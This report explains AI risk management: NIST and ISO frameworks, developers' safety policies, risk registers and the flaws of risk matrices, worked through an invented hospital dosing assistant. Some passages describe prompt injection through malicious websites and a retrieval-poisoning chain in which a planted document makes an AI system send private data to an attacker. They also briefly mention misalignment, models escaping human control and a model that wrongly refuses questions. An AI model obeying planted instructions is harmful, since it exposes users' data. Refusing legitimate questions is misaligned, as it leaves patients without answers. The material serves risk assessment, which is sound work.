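NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and applies to any kind of AI. It recommends that an organisation document its risk tolerance, the likelihood and size of each impact, its test sets and measures, the limits beyond which its results may not hold, and the residual risks to buyers and end users. The organisation should also record risks that it cannot or will not measure. For example, the hospital's testers know how often Model C wrongly refuses a question, but not how many of the refused patients would go on to guess a dose. An auditor would look for a record of this gap.

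NIST has matched each part of its framework to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. The standard separates risk assessment (identifying and judging risks) from risk treatment (deciding what to do about them). It also covers internal audits, management reviews, event logs and the division of responsibility with suppliers. An auditor would want to see the latest risk assessment, the treatment plan and the "statement of applicability", in which the organisation lists its chosen controls and explains why it left any out. The auditor would then pick a few controls and ask for proof that staff use them. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 is evidence that a developer manages AI in an orderly way, but the hospital can't use it to find out how often Model A gets a dose wrong.

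ISO/IEC 42005 covers impact assessments, which describe how a system could affect people and society. NIST's *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 Information technology* lists the headings of a draft of the standard. The assessment covers the system's purpose, its intended and unintended uses, its data and model, where and in which languages people will use it, and who has an interest in it. It then sets out benefits, harms, possible failures and foreseeable misuse. The heading on languages could matter to the hospital group, because its 500 test questions might all be in English while some of its patients write in Polish.

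NIST found nothing in the draft matching its own recommendations on choosing risk measures, treating risks or managing risks from outside suppliers. An organisation therefore still needs a risk register and a guardrail framework alongside its impact assessment. The auditor would ask for all three, and for the record of who approved the assessment and when it was last reviewed.

### What developers require of themselves

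Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect on 8 July, requires a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all the company's publicly released models. It also covers an internal model if the company judges that the model's risks from misalignment (acting on goals its developers did not intend) or from automated research could significantly exceed those in earlier reports. A Risk Report must contain:

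- the criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess, and a description of how each could come about;
- evaluation results and other evidence about each model's capabilities and behaviour;
- the mitigations in place, and how effective they are;
- any other considerations material to the analysis;
- the absolute risk that remains from each threat after mitigations, and whether the company believes it has crossed the relevant danger thresholds;
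- an assessment of the overall risk;
- an explanation of whether, and why, the benefits justify the risks;
- plans for monitoring and reducing the risks;
- a review of the period since the last report, including changes to mitigations, decisions to use new models internally, and safety goals that the company changed or missed.

Anthropic may conclude that AI systems like its own create a high risk across the industry, but justify going ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk. In that case, it must also compare its models' capabilities and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected its assessment, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

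These additions follow from a change in the policy. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to keeping the absolute risk from its models acceptable regardless of what other developers did. Version 3 turned the most demanding measures into recommendations for the whole industry. The company reasoned that if only careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace of development. It also concluded that nobody can yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Risk Reports therefore explain each decision more fully, but readers have fewer fixed limits to judge it against.

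The public version must note each redaction, and Anthropic aims to give a brief reason for each one. An auditor would ask for the full report, the internal feedback on the draft, and any records produced under the policy's rules on sign-off and external review. The auditor would also need Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, which covers legal duties that go beyond the policy.

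The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compared several companies' policies with the EU Code. At that time, OpenAI was using version 2 of its Preparedness Framework (April 2025), and Google DeepMind was using version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025). OpenAI's staff write a Capabilities Report on whether a model has reached a danger threshold and a Safeguards Report on whether the protections are good enough. Google DeepMind uses a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. An auditor would request these documents from each company. They concern the release of a particular model, whereas Anthropic's Risk Report covers many models on one date.

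### How twelve frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed what twelve companies committed to do in the safety frameworks they published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. The researchers work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, and drew their 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored the sections on identifying, analysing and treating risk, another scored governance, and two more reviewed everything for consistency. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, giving more credit when a company said it "will" do something than when it said it "may consider" it.

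Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, and Cohere was last at 8%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice among the twelve companies for each criterion.

| Area | Median score | Score from copying the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |
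| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 51% |

Most companies could greatly improve their governance by borrowing from competitors, but borrowing would help much less with risk analysis, where no company has a good method to copy. All twelve scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, and many relied on words such as "severe" without any measurable condition. None scored above 10% on looking for previously unidentified kinds of risk. For the risk of a model escaping human control, most companies described research they hoped to do instead of mitigations. Seven of the frameworks scored zero on involving internal audit.

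The totals are low partly because Stelling and colleagues deliberately held a young industry to the standards of much older ones. They also scored only the frameworks' text, so the scores don't reflect unwritten practices or whether a company kept its promises. They give the example of xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a model card after committing to share evaluation results. Rankings can also change with the method. Meta scored 21% here but 5% from another rater, AI Lab Watch, which looked at more than the frameworks. The paper discloses that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%.

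According to a later note in the paper, Anthropic's 34% score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which version 3 replaced in February 2026. The score therefore does not cover the Risk Reports described above.

### Do these duties produce more than paperwork?

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU's AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendment was mostly cosmetic because it gave the EU more time without reducing those demands. If she is right, providers will spend the extra months preparing the same files.

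Another objection is that a company can meet a documentation duty without becoming any safer. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks may be more useful for companies' own learning than for holding them to account. SB 53 could even encourage vagueness, because it penalizes large developers for breaking their own frameworks, and those that promise less have fewer commitments to break. State of California's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025) sets the penalty at up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, so a single fine is unlikely to change a decision about a major release. An analysis for the California Assembly described the bill's approach as "very light-touch".

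*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al.) replies that disclosure is a first step that gives governments something to verify. Policymakers who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. Companies also hold much of the technical expertise. SB 53 therefore lets them design their own risk practices but requires them to disclose the evidence, so that public bodies can check it and write better rules later. The law also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

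This is a good answer to the charge of useless paperwork only if someone has the material and staff to check it. The EU's AI Office has more material to work with, since it receives the evaluation results, the random samples and the unredacted reasoning, while California's Office of Emergency Services receives summaries. Neither office has shown that it has enough staff. *Trust but Verify* advises California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment, and the chairs who drafted the EU chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff.

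## How does a risk register record severity and mitigation?

Several of the reports described above must state how much risk remains after mitigations. Between reports, staff use a risk register to keep those estimates current and track work to reduce the risks. The register is usually a table with one row, called an entry, for each risk. According to University Hospitals Sussex's *Risk Management Policy* (2022), a register exists to "evidence and drive risk management activities". A register that staff fill in once for an auditor and then ignore provides evidence but doesn't drive those activities.

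### A vague entry and a usable one

Some registers contain one-word entries, such as "bias". Nobody can test for, estimate or fix a risk described this way, because the word could refer to many different problems. NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), whose advice on registers mostly carries over to AI, gives a similar example: "I'm worried about floods" is impossible to analyse. The improved version states a cause, an event and a consequence: a hurricane's storm surge floods the data centre and damages critical file servers, so the business loses revenue.

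The invented hospital group could make "bias" a usable entry by writing, "The approved medicines list is only in English, so the assistant misreads a question written in Polish and gives the wrong dose, and the patient takes a harmful amount." Testers can then translate the dosing questions into Polish and count the wrong answers. The pharmacy can translate the list, and the group can find out how many of its patients write in Polish.

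A full entry has about a dozen fields:

| Field | What staff enter | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A code that never changes | Staff attach a test result to the wrong risk |
| Scenario | Cause, event and consequence | Nobody knows what to test or prevent |
| People affected | Who could be harmed, including groups the tests missed | A good average hides harm to a small group |
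| Severity | How bad the consequence would be | A rare death ranks below a common nuisance |
| Likelihood | How often it would happen in a stated period | Readers compare a monthly figure with a yearly one |
| Inherent level | The risk before mitigations | Nobody knows how much harm a broken filter would let through |
| Mitigations | Specific measures, with planned ones marked as planned | Readers count a safeguard that doesn't exist yet |
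| Residual level | The risk after mitigations | Nobody can compare the risk with the tolerance |
| Owner | One named person | A deadline passes and nobody has to explain why |
| Evidence | Links to the tests behind each figure | A guess looks the same as a measurement |
| Status | Open, accepted or closed, with the date | An old problem looks solved |
| Review trigger | The changes that reopen the entry | An acceptance outlasts the conditions it relied on |

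A risk register needs separate fields for mitigations and for evidence of how well they work, because a mitigation can be in place without working. University Hospitals Sussex calls the mitigation a "control" and the evidence "assurance". The hospital group's reply filter is a control, and its test results are assurance.

The inherent level is hard to fill in because, as NIST points out, most organisations have already taken at least small steps against a risk. NIST's template therefore records the "current" risk instead. Similarly, Model A's 2% rate of dangerous answers already reflects whatever safety training its developer gave it, so it is the inherent level only from the hospital's point of view. The entry should therefore list the mitigations that the figure does not reflect.

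Swansea Bay NHS's *Risk Register Guide* (2019) asks for three scores: the score when staff first identified the risk, the current score, and the score the risk could reach if they took every possible remedial action. The difference between the second and third scores shows how much risk the organisation could still remove. Staff must also state whether the existing controls are adequate, which makes it harder to list a weak control without assessing it.

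This much detail can make a register too long to read. NIST's solution is to keep the register as a summary and link each entry to a "risk detail record" with the full scenario, the assumptions, the people involved in each decision and the dates.

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, add four things an auditor needs to trace and check the entries: the scope of the staff's search for risks, the assumptions they made, the methods they used, and a history of changes. For the hospital, the scope is adult patients, and one assumption is that they will ask 100,000 dosing questions a year. The history matters most just before a launch. If someone lowers a likelihood score in the final week, an auditor should be able to see who did it and what new evidence they had.

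### How to find risks and phrase them

A register can include only risks that someone has identified. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to start with published lists of AI risks. It says they should leave out a listed risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and should document the reason. Testers then use open-ended red-teaming to look for dangers outside the known categories. For example, developers once assumed that a model could help with biological weapons only through what it had learned in training. Models that can read very long documents might also acquire the necessary knowledge during use, so developers have to revise their risk estimates.

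Ziosi and colleagues note that many incident databases depend on voluntary reports, which may favour the events that attracted most attention over the most frequent or serious ones. They also cite a warning that a list of risks can seem complete when it isn't. One remedy is a structured "what if" session, a safety engineering technique in which a group works through prompts on topics such as timing and amounts. The hospital's pharmacists might ask what happens if a patient gives their weight in pounds, or asks about a medicine that the manufacturer withdrew yesterday.

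People in such sessions tend to focus on dangers they have recently heard about and to overestimate their ability to cope, two of the biases NIST warns about. NIST also recommends separate entries for combinations of risks. For example, the reply filter might fail on a night when no pharmacist is on call, which could be much worse than either failure alone.

Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, offer a pattern for phrasing what the group finds. Their Agentic Risk and Capability framework is for AI agents, systems that can take actions such as searching the web or editing files. Each risk in the register should have three parts:

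- **An element** is the part of the system where the risk starts. It can be a component such as the model or its tools, a feature of the design such as access rights, or a capability such as internet search.
- **A failure mode** is the way things go wrong. The agent may perform badly, an outsider may manipulate it, or a tool or resource it depends on may break down.
- **A hazard** is the resulting harm, such as a data breach or danger to a user.

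One of their examples is "Opening vulnerabilities to prompt injection attacks via malicious websites". In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that the agent will read. Here the element is internet access, the failure mode is manipulation by an outsider, and almost any of the listed hazards could follow.

The pattern is useful because it separates risks that look identical to a patient. The hospital's assistant might give a harmful dose because Model A gets a fact wrong, because the medicines list is out of date, or because a patient has pasted in text from a website with hidden instructions. The hazard is the same in each case, but testing Model A more thoroughly would not fix an out-of-date list, so the group needs three entries, perhaps with three owners.

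Khoo and colleagues provide a draft register as a starting point. Its entries on unqualified advice in fields such as medicine and on false information presented as fact are close to the hospital's problem. Both are generic, so the hospital would have to add details of its own patients, figures and safeguards. Not every combination of element and failure mode makes sense, and Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only risks supported by academic research or industry cases. This keeps the register short but could exclude dangers nobody has seen yet, which open-ended red-teaming is meant to find.

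### A five-by-five scale

Most registers score severity and likelihood from 1 to 5. BSO (2026), which provides services to Northern Ireland's health system, publishes a typical scale. The scale describes severity separately for complaints, staffing, finance and other matters. The descriptions for physical and psychological harm are shown here in shortened form.

| Score | Severity | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
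| 1 | Negligible: minimal injury, little or no treatment | Rare: will probably never happen |
| 2 | Minor: 1–3 extra days in hospital | Unlikely: not expected, but possible |
| 3 | Moderate: 4–15 extra days in hospital | Possible: might happen occasionally |
| 4 | Major: long-term incapacity | Likely: will probably happen, but not persistently |
| 5 | Catastrophic: death, or several permanent injuries | Almost certain: will undoubtedly happen, possibly often |

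Staff multiply the two scores. A result of 1–3 is a low risk, 4–6 moderate, 8–12 high and 15–25 extreme. BSO advises them to base the likelihood score on a predicted frequency if they can, otherwise on a probability within a set period, and on the verbal descriptions only if they have no numbers.

The likelihood score refers to the consequence. Without a filter, Model A is almost certain to give dangerous answers, about 2,000 a year. But a patient has to follow one to be harmed, and many patients will check with a pharmacist or notice that the dose looks odd. Suppose the hospital group gives the risk a severity of 5, because a wrong dose could kill, and a likelihood of 3, because a death might happen occasionally. The score is 15, which is extreme. Scoring the likelihood of a dangerous answer instead would give 25. The group doesn't know how many patients would act on a bad answer, so the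 3 is a judgement and should be listed with the entry's assumptions.

Scales also define the same words differently. In the hazard scale from the NHS's *111 Referral Standard*, severity depends partly on how many patients are affected, so one death is "major" and several are "catastrophic". On BSO's scale, a single death is "catastrophic" and "major" describes an injury that the patient survives. An auditor comparing two registers therefore needs the scale used in each.

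Some organisations also use scores to decide which risks need mitigation at all. Khoo and colleagues apply their framework to an imaginary company's research assistant, which searches the web, and find 38 possible risks. The company requires mitigation only for risks that score at least 3 for impact and at least 4 for likelihood, which leaves ten risks with 17 safeguards between them. In a second imaginary case, a more cautious company with a tool that writes and runs software lowers the likelihood threshold to 3, which leaves 25 of 48 risks. Thresholds save work, but a minimum likelihood score can exclude rare catastrophes from mitigation. Under the first company's thresholds, the hospital's risk of a fatal dose, which scored 5 for severity and 3 for likelihood, would need no mitigation.

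### Which safeguard must hold at which level of risk

A score alone does not tell staff how good a safeguard has to be. Campos and colleagues, several of whom work at SaferAI, the organisation that scored the twelve company frameworks, designed a register for this purpose. Each entry contains:

- the risk owner;
- the inherent and residual level of the risk for the developer's riskiest model;
- the key risk indicators (KRIs), which are measurable signs of how large the risk is;
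- the state of the mitigations and the key control indicators (KCIs), which are measurable signs of how well they work;
- a mapping that states which KCI level the developer must achieve once a KRI reaches a given level, and how much residual risk to expect;
- an action plan for the short and medium term, with deadlines, responsibilities and resources.

Recording the riskiest model prevents a company with many models from reporting an average that understates its highest risk. The company needs to specify whether "riskiest" means before or after mitigations, because a capable model with strong safeguards may leave less residual risk than a weaker model with none.

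The mapping consists of if-then rules. Campos and colleagues give a fictional example: if a model scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, the developer must secure it against theft at level 3 on a security scale. The rule is meant to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. The 60% is the KRI threshold, the security level is the KCI threshold, and the limit on damage is the risk tolerance. Fixing any two determines the third. If the developer can't reach the required KCI level, development must stop until it can.

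In the invented hospital case, suppose the group has agreed that no more than 300 dangerous answers a year may reach patients. With 100,000 questions a year, the share of dangerous answers that the filter must catch is 1 − 300 ÷ (100,000 × the model's rate of dangerous answers).

| Rate of dangerous answers (KRI) | Dangerous answers a year without a filter | Share the filter must catch (KCI) |
|---|---|---|
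| 1% (Model C) | 1,000 | 70% |
| 2% (Model A) | 2,000 | 85% |
| 3% (Model B) | 3,000 | 90% |

If 2% of Model A's answers are dangerous, the filter must catch at least 85% of them. The group should write down this rule, like the test plan, before it sees any results.

The hospital can do this because multiplying the rate of dangerous answers by the number of questions gives the number of events it wants to limit. No comparable calculation converts a hacking score into an amount of money. Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts, for instance, which hacking task a model would have to complete before a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company rose by ten percentage points. They acknowledge that such links are hard to establish with current methods. For catastrophic risks, the mapping is therefore only as good as the experts' estimates, and the register should show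 who made them.

Developers also need to keep measuring both kinds of indicator after release. NIST prefers indicators that give early warning. A rise in questions about medicines missing from the approved list would give the hospital pharmacy time to act, while a count of patients harmed by wrong doses would come too late to help those patients.

### Choosing a treatment

NIST describes four ways to respond to a risk. The hospital group could use any of them for harmful doses.

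- **Avoid:** the assistant does not answer questions about doses. This removes the risk, but also much of the benefit, and NIST advises organisations to count that loss.
- **Reduce:** the group adds a filter, or lets the assistant quote doses only from approved leaflets.
- **Transfer:** the group buys insurance, so that someone else bears part of the cost.
- **Accept:** the group takes no further action beyond monitoring, because the risk is within its tolerance.

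Transferring or accepting a risk can make a register look better without making anybody safer. An insurer may pay compensation, but the patient has still taken the wrong dose. Ziosi and colleagues leave both out of their account of mitigation for this reason. They also describe an order of preference from older safety standards, which put safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then instructions and warnings, because guards can fail and people may not follow instructions. Quoting doses from approved leaflets is closest to a safe design, the filter is a guard, and a line telling patients to check with a pharmacist is a warning. If the warning is the only mitigation in the entry, an auditor should ask why the other two are missing.

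The EU's AI Act similarly requires providers of high-risk systems to eliminate or reduce risks through design and development as far as is technically feasible. In one of their questions for developers, Punzi and colleagues ask for an analysis of why elimination is not reasonably feasible. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends recording the options an organisation considered and the reasons for its choice. This record helps a later reader tell whether the hospital rejected the leaflet option because it didn't work or because nobody had time to try it.

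The description of a mitigation must also be specific. In Kim and colleagues' rubric, the best mitigations are those that staff could carry out without further specification. "Improve the filter" would fail this test, while "Add the brand names of all approved medicines to the filter, then test it on new questions before launch" would come much closer to passing.

Mitigations can create new risks. NIST gives the example of an extra login step that makes a system more secure but slows down the people who use it. A stricter reply filter at the hospital might block correct answers as well as dangerous ones, so the group needs a separate entry for patients who get no answer.

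### Who may accept what remains

BSO lets each organisation use the score and its band to decide how senior the person managing a risk must be and whether to accept the risk. The NHS scale is more prescriptive, with five levels of acceptability ranging from risks that need no further action to those that are unacceptable. At the middle level, the risk is "undesirable" and staff may accept it only if reducing it further is impractical.

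The invented hospital group might let a service manager accept low risks, the head of pharmacy moderate risks, the medical director high risks and the board extreme risks. The person who accepts a risk need not be the one who works on it. NIST distinguishes responsibility from accountability. In a US federal agency, for example, the official who runs a system may be responsible for its risks, while a different official, who authorises its use, is accountable for them. NIST does not require this arrangement, but it wants the organisation to state clearly who has each role.

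Campos and colleagues propose that senior managers own the risks, that a chief risk officer advise and challenge them without owning any risks, and that the board oversee the managers' decisions. They argue that without a chief risk officer, deadlines and short-term performance are likely to take priority over safety.

The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to judge the residual risk acceptable for each hazard and for the system as a whole. A hospital's register could have thirty entries, each just within its tolerance, and the combined risk could still be too high to release the assistant. Ziosi and colleagues found that AI developers' frameworks often don't explain how to combine risks. The risks of a privacy breach and a wrong dose are hard to add together, and it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole system unacceptable. The hospital group can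 at least settle the second question for itself by agreeing before the tests that any entry above its tolerance will delay the launch.

### The entry for Model A

In the group's first test, which is in the guardrail framework, the reply filter caught 80% of Model A's dangerous answers. At that rate, 400 of the 2,000 dangerous answers a year still reach patients. The tolerance is 300, so the entry stays open.

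The owner then looks at the answers the filter missed and finds that many used brand names. The pharmacy adds these names to the filter, and testers try it on new questions. The filter now catches 90% of dangerous answers, which leaves 200 a year. The table shows the invented entry before and after this work.

| Field | After the first test | After the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | MED-01 | MED-01 |
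| Scenario | Model A gets a dose wrong, the filter misses the error, and a patient takes a harmful amount | Unchanged |
| People affected | Adult patients; nobody has tested doses for children | Unchanged |
| Severity | 5 | 5 |
| Likelihood | 3 without the filter, 2 with it | Unchanged |
| Inherent level | 2,000 dangerous answers a year; score 15 | Unchanged |
| Mitigations | Reply filter, catches 80%; brand names planned | Reply filter with brand names, catches 90% |
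| Residual level | 400 dangerous answers a year; score 10 | 200 dangerous answers a year; score 10 |
| Owner | Head of pharmacy | Head of pharmacy |
| Evidence | Dosing test, first filter test | Dosing test, both filter tests |
| Status | Open: 100 above tolerance | Accepted by the medical director, with monitoring |
| Review trigger | New model version, instructions or medicines list | The same, or a forecast of 300 or more dangerous answers a year |

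The inherent level does not change, because the group improved the filter and did not change Model A. The number of dangerous answers has halved, but the residual score stays at 10 because a five-step scale is too coarse to show the difference. The decision to close the entry therefore depends on the number of dangerous answers. If the retest had shown that the filter caught 84%, 320 dangerous answers would have reached patients and the entry would have stayed open.

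While the entry was open, the group had two easier ways to close it. It could have raised the tolerance to 400, but that would have protected nobody, and the change history would have shown that the group did so after seeing the result. It could also have launched at fewer hospitals. With 75,000 questions a year and the original filter, exactly 300 dangerous answers would have reached patients. But the risk per question would have stayed the same, so a group that wants to protect individual patients should also set a limit on that risk.

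The accepted risk leaves a margin of 100 dangerous answers a year. Any one of three changes would use it up: a rise in Model A's error rate from 2% to 3%, a rise in use from 100,000 to 150,000 questions, or a fall in the filter's catch rate from 90% to 85%. Two smaller changes could together exceed it. If the error rate rose to 2.5% and use rose to 130,000 questions, 325 dangerous answers a year would reach patients. The head of pharmacy should therefore recalculate the total regularly instead of waiting for a single figure to reach one of these levels.

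## Can severity and likelihood scores be trusted?

Severity and likelihood scores are good enough to sort risks roughly, but not to rank them or decide whether one is acceptable. For example, the invented hospital group's score for harmful doses stayed at 10 even though a better filter had halved the number of dangerous answers reaching patients.

Severity and likelihood scores usually come from a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis, severity on the other and a rating in each cell. By 2008, national and international standards had encouraged many organisations to adopt these grids, although little research had tested whether they improve decisions. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) examined their mathematics and found faults more serious than coarseness.

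### A ranking in reverse

Suppose a company uses these bands and multiplies the two scores.

| Score | Chance in a year | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.1% | Under $10,000 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | Up to $100,000 |
| 3 | 1% to 10% | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | 10% to 50% | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | Over 50% | Over $10 million |

It has three risks to rank. Each risk's expected loss is its chance of happening in a year multiplied by the loss it would cause, which gives the average loss per year over a very long time.

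| Risk | Likelihood × loss | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of losing $50,000 | 5 × 2 | 10 | $30,000 |
| 0.8% chance of losing $9 million | 2 × 4 | 8 | $72,000 |
| 0.05% chance of losing $1 billion | 1 × 5 | 5 | $500,000 |

The scores rank the risks in reverse order of average cost, so a company that trusted them would address the least expensive risk first and the most expensive last.

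One cause is the width of the bands. A 0.1% chance of losing $1 million is at the lower edge of the second risk's cell, but its expected loss is $1,000, 1/72 of the second risk's. The top band has no upper limit, so losses of $11 million and $1 billion both score 5. Cox calls this "range compression" and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

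Multiplying the scores adds a separate error. A 5% chance of losing $500,000, a 0.5% chance of losing $5 million and a 0.05% chance of losing $50 million all have an expected loss of $25,000, but they score 9 (3 × 3), 8 (2 × 4) and 5 (1 × 5). Each step in this part of the scale stands for roughly a tenfold increase, yet moving from 1 to 2 only doubles the product, and moving from 4 to 5 raises it by only a quarter. Rare catastrophes therefore score too low. Adding the scores would give 6 in all three cases, but the 60% chance of losing $50,000 would still top the first list because the bands would be just as wide.

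Cox found that matrices can do worse than random guessing when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that worse outcomes are rarer. The company's three risks follow this pattern. Its matrix got all three pairs wrong, while a coin toss would have got half right on average. Many AI risk registers probably look similar, since minor mistakes are common and developers work hardest to make the worst outcomes rare.

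The scores are also a poor guide to spending. If $20,000 would halve either the first risk or the third, the company would reduce its expected loss by $15,000 a year on the first and $250,000 on the third. Expected loss isn't the only reasonable way to rank risks. A company that could not survive a $1 billion loss should give that risk more weight than its expected loss suggests, but then ranking it last is even harder to defend.

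### How consistently people use a matrix

Cox also argues that nobody can assign a severity band objectively when the consequences are uncertain. A wrong dose, for example, might cause nausea or death. Without the filter, two of the hospital's pharmacists could score this risk differently without either making a mistake. One might score the worst outcome, a death that could happen occasionally, at 5 × 3 = 15. The other might score a more typical outcome, one to three extra days in hospital that will probably happen, at 2 × 4 = 8. On the BSO scale, 15 is extreme and 8 is high, so the group's rules would send the risk to the board under the first score and to the medical director under the second.

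*Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices* (Ball and Watt, 2013) examines ratings of hazards in public leisure activities, including travel. Assessors could give the same hazard vastly different ratings, and the ratings remained widely scattered even after long reflection and learning. The paper traces these disagreements to differences in worldview and belief that assessors seldom mention. If people who assess AI risks are similar, defining the severity and likelihood bands better will not be enough to make them agree, and the register should record the reasons for each score.

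Bias can make severity and likelihood scores less reliable. Pickering notes in *Risk matrices* that people use matrices to justify proposals and to show that a control has reduced a risk. In both cases, the person choosing the score may want a particular result.

Readers can also misunderstand a correctly completed risk matrix. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised experiments with 2,699 members of the UK public. Participants answered 18 questions comparing flood risks, such as which of two risks a protective measure had reduced more. In the first experiment, people with a standard matrix got an average of 7.6 questions right, compared with 7.2 for people who read a short paragraph instead, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

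The second experiment changed the labels on the scales. The researchers told all participants that each step stood for a fivefold increase. Participants who saw the labels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 averaged 7.6 correct answers, while those who saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 averaged 10.4. Some questions became easier because people could read the answer from the new labels, but a large improvement remained when the researchers left those questions out. According to the Winton Centre's *The Risk Matrix*, a leaflet from the same Cambridge research group, people using a redesigned matrix got 11 right, and the UK's 2020 National Risk Register used a matrix of that shape.

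Few of the participants had used risk matrices before, and none had to score a risk themselves. The results are therefore more relevant to a release committee reading a matrix than to the staff who fill it in. Clearer labels are an easy improvement for a committee, but participants who had them still got about four in ten questions wrong.

### What a matrix is good for

Matrices remain popular because a group can sort thirty risks in an afternoon, with little data and no statistical training, and fit the result on one page. Defenders add that the discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating. For example, when two pharmacists score the same risk 15 and 8, talking it through can show that they had different outcomes in mind. Defenders also object that critics analyse the grid on its own, whereas a competent team would read it alongside its notes and evidence.

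This is a good defence of using a matrix to start an assessment. Ball and Watt's findings suggest that discussion often won't produce agreement, but knowing that people disagree is still useful. The defence is much weaker when a group uses a score to decide whether to accept a risk, because by then the group needs to know how much risk remains.

A reasonable compromise is to use the matrix to decide which risks to study first, and to require staff to estimate the size of any risk with the top severity score, however unlikely it seems. This rule would have made the company's staff estimate the size of the risk that had a 0.05% chance of losing $1 billion.

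According to Ziosi and colleagues, the EU's Code of Practice accepts risk estimates as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or another adequate format, so it doesn't require anything more exact than a matrix. Its examples range from a single word such as "moderate" to a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros. An auditor who receives only a single word should ask for the estimate behind it.

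### Fixed anchors and step-by-step estimates

Some critics would abandon these scales. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for fully quantitative assessment, using ranges and probability distributions to show uncertainty. For many AI risks, there is too little data to do this well.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) applies a method from industries such as nuclear power and aerospace, in which engineers trace how an accident could unfold and estimate the probability of each sequence of events. The AI version keeps severity and likelihood levels, but ties each severity level to a fixed amount of harm and each likelihood level to a fixed probability.

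| Severity level | Deaths, at least | Comparable event |
|---|---|---|
| 1, marginal but non-trivial | 1 | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2, tragic | 20 | A plane crash |
| 3, severe | 700 | Hurricane Katrina |
| 4, devastating | 40,000 | The Iraq War |
| 5, extreme | 3.5 million | The Second World War |
| 6, globally catastrophic | 500 million | A third world war |

The scale sets equivalent amounts for other kinds of harm, so $10 million in damage is also level 1. Almost every likelihood level covers a tenfold range of odds within a stated period, such as one year, and comes with familiar comparisons. Level 8 is a chance of at least 1 in 10, like rolling a six. Level 2 is a chance between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a million, like a random person being struck by lightning in a given year.

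Assessors choose a likelihood level by breaking the scenario into steps. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system can add outside documents to its reference library. An attacker plants a document containing hidden instructions, which the system stores and later retrieves while handling a routine question. The system then follows the instructions and sends private data to the attacker. Assessors estimate the chance of each step, assuming the earlier steps have happened, and combine the results. If a red team had got past a safety filter in 30% of its attempts, that figure would be partial evidence for one step. Assessors also work backwards from the harm to look for routes they have missed.

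The hospital group could do the same for harmful doses. With the improved filter, about 200 dangerous answers reach patients each year. If one patient in ten acted on such an answer, and one in twenty of those suffered serious harm, the assistant would seriously harm one patient a year. If half the patients acted on it, the figure would be five. The group has no evidence on how many patients act on these answers or how many of those are harmed, so studying what patients do with the answers would probably be more useful than debating the likelihood score further.

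In a team, assessors first make separate estimates, then compare their reasoning if the results differ widely. The team adopts the highest estimate that remains to avoid understating the risk, so one pessimistic assessor can have a lot of influence.

The method still ends with a matrix, which converts each pair of severity and likelihood levels into a risk level from 0 to 9. But Wisakanto and colleagues set these risk levels directly instead of multiplying ranks, which gives rare catastrophes more weight. An event that will probably kill one person has risk level 4, while one with less than a 1 in 10 million chance of killing 500 million people has level 6. Wide bands remain a problem, since 50,000 deaths and 3 million deaths have the same severity level. The severity table should also be checked before it is copied, because the threshold for job losses falls from 12 million at level 4 to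 15,000 at level 5, presumably a misprint.

This kind of assessment needs experts from several fields, detailed access to the system and a lot of time. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates may not be perfectly reproducible, and that there is little to check them against when an event has never happened. Their tool was an early spreadsheet in its first user tests, and they left it to future studies to examine whether different assessors reach consistent results.

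### Quantitative risk models

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) goes further and estimates the damage itself. The researchers, who work at SaferAI, multiply how often someone starts a harmful sequence of events by the probability that it succeeds and by the harm if it does. They first estimate the risk without AI, then how much AI adds.

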